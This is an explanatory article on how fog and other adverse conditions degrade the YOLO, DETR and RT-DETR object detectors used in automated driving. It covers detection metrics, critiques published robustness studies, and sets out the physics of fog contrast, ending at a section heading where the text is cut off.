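# How fog, low sun and occlusion degrade object detectors in automated driving: YOLO, DETR and RT-DETR

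## How do YOLO, DETR and RT-DETR find objects, and how are they scored?

An object detector is a neural network that finds objects of interest in an image. It returns a list of rectangular boxes marking where the objects are, each with a class label such as "car" or "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles run detectors on their camera images many times a second to find other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signs and traffic lights. Much of the research on bad weather and poor light uses detectors from three families: YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), DETR (Detection Transformer) and RT-DETR (Real-Time Detection Transformer). Fog, low sun, darkness and obstructions can make all three miss objects they would find on a clear day.

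### From a box to the brakes

The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) divides the working parts of an automated vehicle into perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle is), planning and control. Detection is part of perception. Tracking software usually links the boxes from successive frames and estimates how each object is moving. A box in a single image doesn't show how far away the object is, so the vehicle has to get the distance from radar, lidar (laser ranging), a second camera or the geometry of the road. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering and braking.

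If the detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor picks the pedestrian up, the planner treats the road as clear. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) link missed detections to a failure to react to real hazards and false ones to "phantom" braking. A late detection leaves the vehicle less distance to brake.

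How much a missed object matters depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. With driver assistance (levels 1 and 2 on the scale of the standards body SAE International), the system helps with steering, speed or both, and the human driver must supervise it. With automated driving (levels 3 to 5), the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. Level 3 and 4 systems can do this only within their operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, for which the developer designed them.

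### YOLO: thousands of candidates, then a clean-up

A YOLO detector might receive an image from a forward-facing camera, resized to 640 by 640 pixels. The first part of the network, the backbone, uses convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide across the image) to turn the image into grids of numbers called feature maps. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or lettering. The second part, the neck, combines coarse and fine feature maps so that the network can use both context and detail.

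The last part, the head, makes a prediction at every cell of three grids, with 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. This produces 8,400 candidate boxes for each image, however many objects it contains. Each candidate has four numbers for the box and one score for each class. YOLO is fast because it does all of this in a single pass through the network.

Nearly all the candidates lie on background and have scores close to zero, so a simple threshold removes them. The rest include many duplicates because of how the network is trained. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own paper on a recent version, describes a dense head for which training selects ten candidates per real object as positive examples. The extra examples make learning easier, but they also teach the network to put several boxes on the same car.

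Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains until none are left. This works well for a lone car but can delete correct boxes in a crowd, where two overlapping boxes may belong to two people.

YOLOv10, from Tsinghua University, removed the need for NMS by adding a second head that learns to give exactly one box per object. YOLO26 has both this one-to-one head, which returns at most 300 detections, and a dense head, which uses NMS. Jocher and colleagues name the one-to-one head as the default in their June 2026 paper, but the online documentation from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, lists the dense head as the default. Ultralytics gives accuracy as the reason, since the dense head scores 0.6 to 0.8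 points higher on the standard COCO benchmark. Two published results for "YOLO26" may therefore come from different procedures.

Small objects are a known weak point. Jocher and colleagues point out that the finest grid has cells 8 pixels wide, so an object smaller than that may contain no grid point. The usual training rule then gives it no candidates, and the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 avoids this by enlarging such boxes, but only when picking candidates. This matters for driving because a stop sign 75 cm wide, 50 metres ahead of a camera with a 60-degree field of view, is only about 8 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide image.

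### DETR: a fixed set of queries

Facebook AI Research introduced DETR in 2020. Like YOLO, it first uses a convolutional backbone to turn the image into a feature map, but the later stages differ.

DETR passes the feature map to a transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models. The first half of the transformer, the encoder, uses attention, which updates the features at each position with a weighted mix of the features at all the other positions. The network computes the weights from the features themselves. Information from the left edge of the image can thus affect the features at the right edge in one step, whereas in a convolutional network it has to pass through many layers.

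The second half, the decoder, starts from a fixed number of object queries, 100 in the original version. A query is a list of numbers, learned during training, that serves as a slot for one possible object. Each decoder layer updates the queries with information from the image features and from the other queries. Every query then yields either a class and a box or the label "no object". An image with six cars should give six boxes and 94 "no object" labels.

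DETR learns to detect each object with only one query. During training, a procedure called Hungarian matching pairs each real object with its own query, choosing the set of pairs with the lowest total mismatch score. A pair's score is high when the predicted class is wrong or the box is far off. Suppose query 1 scores 0.20 for a car and 0.30 for a cyclist, while query 2 scores 0.25 for the car and 0.90 for the cyclist. Pairing query 1 with the car, its best match, leaves query 2 with the cyclist and gives a total of 1.10. The procedure chooses the opposite pairing because its total is only 0.55. Training then pushes every unmatched query towards "no object", including any query that found a car already matched to another. Because training treats duplicates as errors, DETR needs no NMS.

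DETR's encoder takes a lot of computation because it relates every position in the feature map to every other. Doubling the map's width and height gives four times as many positions and sixteen times as many pairs. The original DETR limits the computation by using one coarse feature map, which makes small objects harder to detect. It also needs very long training. Later variants such as Deformable DETR restrict attention to a few sampled points and learn faster.

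### RT-DETR: a cheaper encoder and better starting points

RT-DETR, from the Chinese company Baidu, keeps DETR's queries and one-to-one matching but changes the earlier stages. Its backbone produces feature maps at several scales, as YOLO's does. The encoder applies attention only to the coarsest map, which has few positions, and uses convolutions to combine the scales because they need much less computation. The finer maps remain available for detecting small objects.

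RT-DETR's second change is to the queries. In DETR, they start out the same for every image, so the decoder must work out where to search. RT-DETR first scores the encoder's features by how likely each is to belong to an object, then passes the highest-scoring ones (300 in the standard version) to the decoder as starting points. Few road scenes contain close to 300 objects, so the limit is generous. The decoder then refines boxes and classes as in DETR, again without NMS.

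### Current versions and tested versions

The detectors now on offer differ from those in the robustness literature. Ultralytics lists YOLO26, released in January 2026, as its latest model, and has announced YOLO27 but given no launch date. Jocher and colleagues name RT-DETRv4, D-FINE, DEIMv2 and RF-DETR among the recent real-time descendants of DETR.

Vassilev and colleagues tested YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two sizes of the original DETR (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones) and RT-DETR. They left out YOLOv10 because they judged its improvement over YOLOv9 to be minor. Bernotas (2026) compared YOLOv8s, YOLOv12s and RT-DETR-L (the final letter gives the model's size) with two older detectors in *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Reda, El sheimy and Moussa used YOLO11 and RT-DETR in *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception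 in Autonomous Driving*. None of the three studies tested YOLO26, so they don't show whether its higher COCO scores carry over to fog.

### Scoring five boxes

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with hand-drawn ones. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If a hand-drawn box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The usual threshold of 0.50 is lenient, since a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass.

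Now suppose an image shows four cars, A to D, and a detector returns five boxes.

| Box | Confidence score | Nearest car | IoU | Verdict at IoU 0.50 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | 0.82 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | B | 0.64 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | C | 0.41 | wrong, poor fit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | C | 0.71 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
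| 5 | 0.30 | A | 0.58 | wrong, duplicate | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, here three out of five, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here three out of four, or 0.75, because no box counts as a correct detection of car D. Both figures depend on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, only the first three boxes remain, so precision rises to 0.67 and recall drops to 0.50.

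Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single score threshold. The evaluator goes down the list in order of score, as in the table, and notes the best precision available at each level of recall or higher. In the example, this is 1.00 for the first two cars, 0.75 for the third, and zero for the fourth, which the detector never finds. The average over the four cars is 0.69. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP). For mAP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.50. The stricter mAP50-95 averages the results at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and researchers often call it simply "mAP". At an IoU threshold of 0.75, only box 1 would count as correct, and the AP in the example would fall to 0.25.

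AP can also hide a loss that matters on the road. Suppose haze lowers the score of box 4 from 0.55 to 0.20 and changes nothing else. Box 4 moves to the bottom of the list, and AP drops only from 0.69 to 0.65. But a vehicle that ignores every box scoring below 0.25 no longer detects car C, and its recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50. For safety, recall at the vehicle's actual score threshold is more informative than AP, but many papers don't report it.

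Bernotas trained his detectors further on BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, and tested them on 10,000 of its images at a confidence threshold of 0.25. RT-DETR-L found 81 per cent of the objects, but only 51 per cent of its boxes were correct. YOLOv8s found 68 per cent, and 75 per cent of its boxes were correct. RT-DETR-L seems better at finding objects, but part of the gap may only mean that it gives higher scores to doubtful boxes, and YOLOv8s would also find more objects at a lower threshold. RT-DETR-L's lead in mAP50, which does not depend on this threshold, is much smaller, at 0.551 to 0.510. Bernotas trained each model only once, so differences in the third decimal place, such as those between his two YOLO versions, mean little.

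### Can the confidence score be trusted?

A score of 0.80 looks like a probability, but nothing guarantees that 80 per cent of the boxes with that score are correct. Where scores and success rates do agree, the detector is well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far they are apart. The evaluator sorts the N boxes into bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

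where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are correct, and confidence_b is their average score. Zero is perfect.

Two bins are enough for the five boxes above. The four boxes with scores over 0.50 average 0.775, and three are correct, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.025. The one box below 0.50 has a score of 0.30 and is wrong, so the gap is 0.30. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.08.

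ECE is calculated only from the boxes a detector returns, so it leaves out car D, which has no box and therefore no score to put in a bin. If the image held ten more cars and the detector missed them all in fog, ECE would still be 0.08, but recall would fall from 0.75 to 0.21. A detector that returned only box 1 would have a better ECE, 0.05, despite finding only one of the four cars. A detector can therefore have a low ECE in fog while missing most of the cars, so ECE is informative only alongside recall.

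Calibration also affects comparisons between detector families. Vassilev and colleagues discard detections with scores below 0.20 from every model. This can discard too many detections from a model that tends to give low scores and keep too many from one that tends to give high scores.

### What the training images leave out

Developers usually start with a network already trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of over 330,000 everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. This pretraining teaches the network to recognize edges, textures, shapes and common objects, including cars, people and stop signs. Developers then often fine-tune the network by training it further on images from the intended setting. Vassilev and colleagues ran COCO-pretrained models on driving scenes without fine-tuning them, so their results describe general-purpose detectors rather than ones that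 a manufacturer has prepared for the road.

Domain shift is the difference between the images a detector was trained on and those it is used on. Reda and colleagues tried to measure it by running COCO-pretrained detectors, with no further training, on KITTI, a set of road images from a car-mounted camera. RT-DETR-L's mAP50-95 fell from 53.0 on COCO to 34.3 on KITTI. YOLO11-L fell less, from 55.0 to 51.3, and the smallest model, YOLO11-N, rose from 40.9 to 44.0.

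KITTI has far fewer classes than COCO, so the two tests differ in difficulty, and neither that rise nor the falls are a clean measure of domain shift. The COCO figures for YOLO11 also look too high, because 40.9 is the score that Jocher and colleagues report for the smallest YOLO26, and they put YOLO11 at least 1.6 points lower. The difference between the families on KITTI and the effect of fine-tuning are still too large for these problems to explain away. After 100 passes through the KITTI training images, RT-DETR-L reached 79.1 and YOLO11-L 76.2, which reversed their order.

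Fine-tuning prepares a detector only for what the new images contain, and those are mostly clear scenes in good light. Dense fog is rare in them because camera cars spend few hours driving in it. Foggy images are also harder to label, since annotators cannot draw a box around a car they cannot make out. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues describe the result as a long tail, in which critical events such as a pedestrian crossing in low light rarely appear in the data. BDD100K covers a wide range of weather and includes night scenes, but Bernotas cautions that several of its categories contain comparatively few images.

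The same imbalance affects the test images. Suppose 1 per cent of the objects in a test set are in fog, and a detector's recall is 0.30 on those objects and 0.70 on the rest. Its overall recall is then 0.696, which most papers would round to 0.70.

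## How do the detectors compare when they leave clear daylight?

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how five detectors cope with conditions absent from their training images. They trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested it on fog, rain, snow and night images from ETH Zurich's Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC). The test covered four classes: cars, buses, trucks and people.

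The test included three YOLO versions, DETR and Faster R-CNN, but not RT-DETR. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and works in two stages. It first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box.

| Detector | mAP50 in clear daylight | Loss in fog (%) | Loss in rain (%) | Loss in snow (%) | Loss at night (%) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.6022 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 | 0.73 |
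| YOLOv8m | 0.6698 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.6818 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5594 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.2795 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 | 0.69 |

Each loss is a percentage of the detector's own clear-weather score. For example, YOLO11m's mAP50 falls from 0.6818 in clear daylight to 0.3165 at night, a loss of 53.6 per cent. The last column gives Mahin and colleagues' Weather Robustness Index, which is the average mAP50 over the four ACDC conditions divided by the clear-weather mAP50. On their scale, Faster R-CNN at 0.80 is "moderately robust", the YOLO versions are "moderately weak" and DETR is "weak".

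A detector can retain a larger share of its clear-daylight accuracy and still be less accurate in bad weather. Faster R-CNN has a higher index than YOLO11m but a lower mAP50 in all four conditions, including night (0.278 to 0.317). It loses less because its mAP50 in clear daylight is lower to begin with.

### Weather, country and camera changed together

The zeros in the fog column conceal something odd. Mahin and colleagues count any improvement as a loss of zero, and three of the detectors did improve. Faster R-CNN's mAP50 was 7 per cent higher in fog than in clear daylight. Fog doesn't make cars easier to see, so the foggy ACDC images must be easier than the BDD100K ones in some other way. (The fog may also be too thin to hide much.)

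BDD100K was recorded in the United States and ACDC in Switzerland, with different cameras. Every loss in the table therefore combines the effect of the weather with that of new streets, vehicles and lenses. These effects are hard to separate. In rain, for example, all five detectors lost more than half of their accuracy on buses, and with 200 buses in the rain images this is unlikely to be chance. But Swiss city buses may look different enough from the American ones used in training to lower accuracy even in dry weather.

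ACDC also includes clear-weather photographs of the same places. Scores on those photographs would give a baseline for the same country and camera, but Mahin and colleagues report none.

### Half of the night score rests on 79 vehicles

The mAP50 in the table averages the four classes with equal weight. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks make up under 3 per cent of the objects but account for half of the score's weight.

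They also account for much of the loss. At night YOLO11m lost 22 per cent of its accuracy on cars, 35 per cent on people, 78 per cent on buses and 91 per cent on trucks. Each of the three YOLO versions found five of the 22 trucks, while DETR found eight and Faster R-CNN nine. With so few trucks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a recall of five out of 22 runs from about 10 to 43 per cent, which includes Faster R-CNN's nine out of 22. The fog images contain only 23 buses, so the results for buses in fog are similarly uncertain.

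Recalculated for cars and people alone, the night loss drops to between 27 and 33 per cent for the YOLO versions, 30 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 39 per cent for DETR. The retained share rises to 0.88 for Faster R-CNN, 0.86 to 0.88 for YOLO and 0.83 for DETR. DETR is still last, but the gap between top and bottom is less than half as wide as before, and Faster R-CNN and YOLO11m are practically level. Missing a bus is just as dangerous when buses are rare, but there are too few of them here to rank five detectors, especially as Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once.

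### Is DETR really the most fragile?

DETR's clear-weather mAP50 of 0.28 is half that of Faster R-CNN. In the original DETR paper, the two scored about the same on COCO. A gap this large on clear images suggests a problem unrelated to weather.

The training settings are the most likely cause. Mahin and colleagues trained every detector with the AdamW optimiser, an initial learning rate of 0.001 and 100 passes through the training images. The learning rate sets how far the network's weights move at each training step, and a rate that is too high can stop the network from settling on a good solution. DETR's developers used 0.0001 for the transformer and 0.00001 for the backbone, so the rate used by Mahin and colleagues was ten times higher for the transformer and a hundred times higher for the backbone. Bernotas, who used settings suited to each detector, also used 0.0001 for RT-DETR-L.

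DETR's developers also trained for much longer, with 300 passes through about 118,000 COCO images in their shorter schedule and 500 in their longer one. Counting repeats, the shorter schedule used some 35 million images, against 1.2 million in Mahin and colleagues' study. Starting from COCO-pretrained weights would make up for much of that difference, but Mahin and colleagues don't mention using any. Training with identical settings put DETR at a disadvantage.

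DETR's scores for people are also inconsistent. In fog, its precision was 0.377 and its recall 0.525. Average precision, as normally calculated, can't be less than the product of the two, 0.198, but the reported value is 0.166. Mahin and colleagues either calculated average precision from a different list of boxes than precision and recall, or used a less common method.

DETR missed no more cars than YOLO11m did. It found 76 per cent of cars in clear daylight and 61 per cent at night, while YOLO11m found 76 and 60 per cent. But DETR produced far more false boxes, and only 18 per cent of its car boxes at night were correct, compared with 69 per cent for YOLO11m. DETR was also worse at finding people at night, with recall falling from 55 to 31 per cent, compared with a fall from 55 to 36 per cent for YOLO11m.

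So the evidence that DETR is fragile outside clear daylight is weak. The DETR tested did badly in clear daylight too, and a properly trained one might behave quite differently.

### Which boxes entered the calibration error?

Mahin and colleagues also measured expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence scores and the share of boxes that are correct. YOLO's ECE stays between 0.01 and 0.02 in every condition. Faster R-CNN's rises from 0.20 in clear daylight to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rises from 0.44 in clear daylight to 0.58 at night. Mahin and colleagues conclude that YOLO's confidence scores remain reliable in bad weather.

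That depends on which boxes they counted, and they don't report a minimum score. Researchers usually keep very low-scoring boxes when they calculate average precision. Bernotas, for example, kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. Almost all such boxes are background, with a score near zero and an accuracy of zero, so they look perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a detector returns ten confident boxes with an average score of 0.80, and six of them are correct. Their ECE is 0.20. Now add 190 background boxes with an average score of 0.01, none of them correct. If each group is one bin, the ECE becomes 10/200 × 0.20 + 190/200 × 0.01, or about 0.02. The ECE has fallen from a value typical of Faster R-CNN to one typical of YOLO, although the confident boxes are as overconfident as before.

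This explanation is unconfirmed, but it is consistent with YOLO11m's ECE being lower at night (0.014) than in clear daylight (0.021), even though its mAP50 more than halved. DETR's overconfidence at night is easier to believe, given how many of its boxes were wrong. To compare the families, Mahin and colleagues would have to recalculate ECE using only boxes that score high enough for a vehicle to act on.

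### How much simulated weather before the first failure?

In simulation, researchers add weather to a clear image, so the country and camera stay the same. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) used this approach in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* to measure how much an image can be degraded before detection fails.

They run a detector on a clear image and record the class and position of the object it detects best. Then they add, say, fog at 2.5 per cent of full strength, then 5 per cent, and so on up to 100. The first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the detector gives a different class or a box that no longer overlaps enough with the original one:

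FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) ≠ M(x) }

Here x is the clear image, φ(x, i) is the same image with weather of strength i, and M is the detector's output. If a detector first stops detecting a car at 62.5 per cent fog, the coefficient for that image is 0.625. The detector's score for that condition is the average coefficient over all the images. Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO.

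| Average strength at first failure (%) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | "Detectron2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70 | 61 | 59 | 54 |
| Rain | 62 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Snow | 37 | 15 | 19 | 13 |
| Shadow | 51 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Sun flare | 84 | 53 | 50 | 55 |
| Brightening | 100 | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Darkening | 99 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Overall | 72 | 43 | 43 | 40 |

Faster R-CNN also ranks first here, by a wide margin. But the last-place entry, Detectron2, undermines the ranking. Detectron2 is a software library from Meta that contains several detectors, including Faster R-CNN, and Pettersen and Zhu don't specify which one they ran. If they ran a version of Faster R-CNN, the same architecture ranked both first and last.

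The measure has weaknesses too. It compares a detector with its own output on the clear image, so a detector that makes the same mistake in the clear and foggy images counts as robust. It follows only the best-detected object, which is often large and close, but a vehicle also needs to detect distant pedestrians. Faster R-CNN's perfect score for brightening on all 100 images is doubtful, since the other detectors failed at a quarter of full strength or less. Pettersen and Zhu note that Faster R-CNN sometimes put several boxes on one car, and that using only the best box may have caused errors.

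The simulated conditions also behave differently from real ones. Average confidence dropped sharply for all the detectors as soon as any snow appeared, then partly recovered as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the simulation software. Darkening was the least harmful condition for three of the four detectors, while night was by far the most harmful in the real images that Mahin and colleagues used. Darkening a daytime photograph evidently leaves out much of what makes night difficult.

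Pettersen and Zhu suggest that their scores could help set operating limits, and they describe fog above 70 per cent strength as dangerous for Faster R-CNN. But that figure is an average, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so on many images the detector fails well below it. They point out that nobody has yet converted these strengths into visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour.

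Their second experiment examined training on simulated weather. The Oxford Brookes autonomous racing team had trained a YOLOv5s to find the cones beside a racetrack, and it withstood 83.9 per cent degradation on average. After further training on simulated versions of the seven conditions, it withstood 89.6 per cent. The gain was largest for sun flare, from 65 to 92.5 per cent. The team trained two later versions still further, and these did slightly worse overall but still better than the original. In snow, none of the retrained versions matched the original's 72.4 per cent.

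Pettersen and Zhu interpret this decline as overtraining, in which further training helps less and the network may forget some of what it had learned. Their data fit that interpretation but can't confirm it, because they also changed the training images each time, adding more orange cones at one stage and natural photographs of bad weather at another. The decline could therefore come from the content of the images rather than the amount of training.

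### RT-DETR against YOLO

Neither study includes RT-DETR, so a comparison with YOLO has to come from other work. Reda and colleagues tested COCO-trained detectors on KITTI's road images and found that mAP50-95 fell by about 19 points for RT-DETR-L, to 34.3, but by only about 4 for YOLO11-L, to 51.3. They suggest that convolutional networks are better suited to the structure of road scenes than attention learned from everyday photographs.

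A mismatch between labels could produce the same result. KITTI has separate classes for vans and cyclists, and COCO has neither. A COCO-trained detector marks a cyclist as a person and a bicycle, and KITTI's single box for the cyclist matches neither label. Scoring therefore requires a mapping from COCO labels to KITTI ones. Reda and colleagues don't describe one, and a difference in how they handled the two detectors' labels could account for the gap. Losing one of three equally difficult classes would be enough to lower an average score of 51.3 to 34.2, almost exactly RT-DETR-L's figure, though the match may be a coincidence.

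Fine-tuning on KITTI removes the problem because the detectors then learn KITTI's own labels. After 10 passes through the training images, the gap shrank from 17 points to about 3, with RT-DETR-L at 61.7 and YOLO11-L at 64.9. After 100 passes, RT-DETR-L was ahead. This is consistent with labels having caused most of the original gap, although RT-DETR may also need more examples to adapt.

Reda and colleagues then made three degraded sets of KITTI images, using changes in brightness, noise, blur and distortion. The table gives the average over the three sets.

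| Detector | Passes through KITTI training images | Clean KITTI (mAP50-95) | Degraded KITTI (mAP50-95) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 0 | 34.3 | 32.3 | 0.94 |
| YOLO11-L | 0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 0.91 |
| RT-DETR-L | 10 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 0.79 |
| YOLO11-L | 10 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 0.74 |
| RT-DETR-L | 100 | 79.1 | 56.3 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11-L | 100 | 76.2 | 53.5 | 0.70 |

RT-DETR-L retained a slightly larger share of its accuracy than YOLO11-L at every stage, so there is little sign here that transformers are fragile. The amount of training made a much bigger difference. The RT-DETR-L with no KITTI training retained the largest share of any detector in the table, but it was also the least accurate on degraded images. The Weather Robustness Index is a similar ratio, so it can also make an inaccurate detector look robust.

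Real weather gives no clear winner either. Bernotas broke down his BDD100K results by condition, and the figures below are mAP50-95.

| Detector | Day | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 0.314 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| YOLOv8s | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| YOLOv12s | 0.295 | 0.270 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.179 |

RT-DETR-L leads by day and in snow, trails both YOLO versions in rain, and is level with them at night. It loses the largest share of its daytime accuracy at night, 15 per cent against 8 for the YOLO versions, but only because it was further ahead by day. The test set has reasonable numbers of images for these comparisons (3,929 at night and over 700 each for rain and snow), but only 13 for fog, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

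*Weather-Aware Object Detection Transformer for Domain Adaptation* (Gharatappeh, Yasaei Sekeh and Dhiman, 2025) tests three methods for making RT-DETR more robust to fog. Two of them redesign how its encoder handles fog, for example by reducing attention to the foggiest regions. None of the three consistently beat the standard RT-DETR. If attention were the weak point in fog, some improvement might have been expected, but the lack of it is only weak, indirect evidence that the problem lies elsewhere.

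*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) may offer the fairest comparison, because it tests every detector on the same COCO images and increases the degradation step by step. YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m, YOLOv11-m and RT-DETR-l lost accuracy in a similar way as the degradation became more severe. The degradations were synthetic and only some resemble weather, but no change of country, camera or labels confounded the comparison.

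### Does architecture determine robustness?

This evidence does not justify ranking YOLO, DETR and RT-DETR by robustness. Their order changes with the weather, the training and the measure. Only DETR performed consistently poorly, and the DETR model tested was probably badly trained.

There is somewhat more evidence that Faster R-CNN loses a smaller share of its accuracy at night. It did so in tests by Mahin and colleagues and by Bernotas, and it also did best when Pettersen and Zhu darkened their images. But in both tests on real images, it was less accurate than every YOLO version by day and beat only YOLOv8n, the smallest of them, at night, so its smaller loss is a poor reason to choose it.

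Training seems to matter more than architecture. Bernotas's Faster R-CNN was trained on thousands of night images and lost 7 per cent of its accuracy at night. Mahin and colleagues trained theirs without any, and it lost 50 per cent, or 30 per cent on cars and people alone. The two studies used different classes and accuracy measures, and only Mahin and colleagues trained and tested in different countries, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference between the two losses is far larger than any difference between architectures in either study.

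Research on image classifiers, which label a whole picture without drawing boxes, supports the same conclusion. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests them on images that change gradually, for example towards the style of a cartoon or a painting. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more robust than a standard vision transformer of similar size but less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a more modern training recipe. Which architecture appears more robust therefore depends on which transformer is tested.

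A proper test would train each detector on the same images with settings that suit it, repeat the training several times, and compare results on the same streets in clear and bad weather. The training time helps explain why none of these studies has done this. Bernotas needed 110 hours on one graphics processor to train RT-DETR-L once, so five runs would take about 23 days for that detector alone.

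## How does fog hide objects, and how fast does detection fall as it thickens?

Fog barely lowered the average scores when Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors on real foggy images from ACDC. In other experiments, fog made detectors miss most of the objects they would have found on a clear day. Fog's effect on light explains part of this difference, and the choice of test images may explain much of the rest.

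### How fog changes an image

Fog is a cloud of tiny water droplets at ground level. Droplets between a car and the camera scatter some of the light coming from the car, so less of it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera. This extra light, called airlight, makes the car look pale and hazy.

The standard model follows from what happens in one thin slice of fog. A slice Δ metres thick removes a share βΔ of the light passing through it and adds the same share of airlight. If I is the brightness of the light and A that of the airlight, then

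change in I = −βΔ × I + βΔ × A = −βΔ × (I − A)

Every slice closes the same share of the remaining gap between I and A. A gap that shrinks by a fixed share per metre shrinks exponentially, so after d metres only exp(−βd) of it is left. This gives the fog equation, also known as Koschmieder's law:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness the object would have in clear air. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, so J × t is the object's remaining light in the image. A × (1 − t) is the airlight added between the object and the camera. The attenuation coefficient β measures how thick the fog is. When β is 0.03 per metre, each metre of fog removes about 3 per cent of the remaining light.

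Detectors find objects by differences in brightness and colour, such as the edge between a coat and the wall behind it. If both surfaces are at the same distance, they receive the same airlight, which cancels out when one brightness is subtracted from the other:

I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂) × t

The difference between the two surfaces therefore shrinks in proportion to t, which falls exponentially with distance.

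Meteorologists describe fog by its meteorological optical range, or simply its visibility. This is the distance at which t has fallen to 0.05, so that a black object seen against the horizon keeps 5 per cent of its contrast. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) gives 5 per cent as the lowest contrast that people can make out. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 for the visibility V gives

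V = −ln(0.05) / β ≈ 3 / β

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) cites the official US definition of fog, visibility below 1 kilometre, which means a β of at least 0.003.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a grey wall, 25 metres from the camera. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the coat is 40, the wall 120 and the airlight 220.

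| β (per metre) | Visibility (m) | t at 25 m | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | no limit | 1.00 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.47 | 135 | 173 | 38 |
| 0.06 | 50 | 0.22 | 180 | 198 | 18 |
| 0.12 | 25 | 0.05 | 211 | 215 | 4 |

Doubling β squares t, so the pedestrian fades quickly. In the thickest fog, the coat and the wall differ by only four brightness levels, and random noise in a camera image can be that large.

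### Which objects disappear first?

Fog hides low-contrast objects at shorter distances. Suppose a detector needs a contrast of at least 0.05, and β is 0.06 per metre. A black object against the horizon starts with a contrast of 1 and stays above the limit out to 50 metres. An object that starts at 0.2, such as a grey car against a grey sky, drops below it at 23 metres. A lit tail lamp is much brighter than the airlight, so it remains visible farther away than the car itself.

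Distance makes objects in fog harder to detect by shrinking them in the image and reducing their contrast. A pedestrian 50 metres away covers a quarter as many pixels as one 25 metres away, in fog or in clear air. With β at 0.06, t also falls from 0.22 to 0.05. Small size makes weak contrast worse, because a network can average out noise over the many pixels of a nearby bus but has few to average over for a distant pedestrian.

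Doubling the distance reduces contrast as much as doubling the fog density, because t depends only on their product, βd. A car 50 metres away in fog with a β of 0.03 has the same contrast as one 25 metres away with a β of 0.06. The farther car is only half as wide in the image, though, so it should still be harder to detect.

### A pedestrian dummy in measured fog

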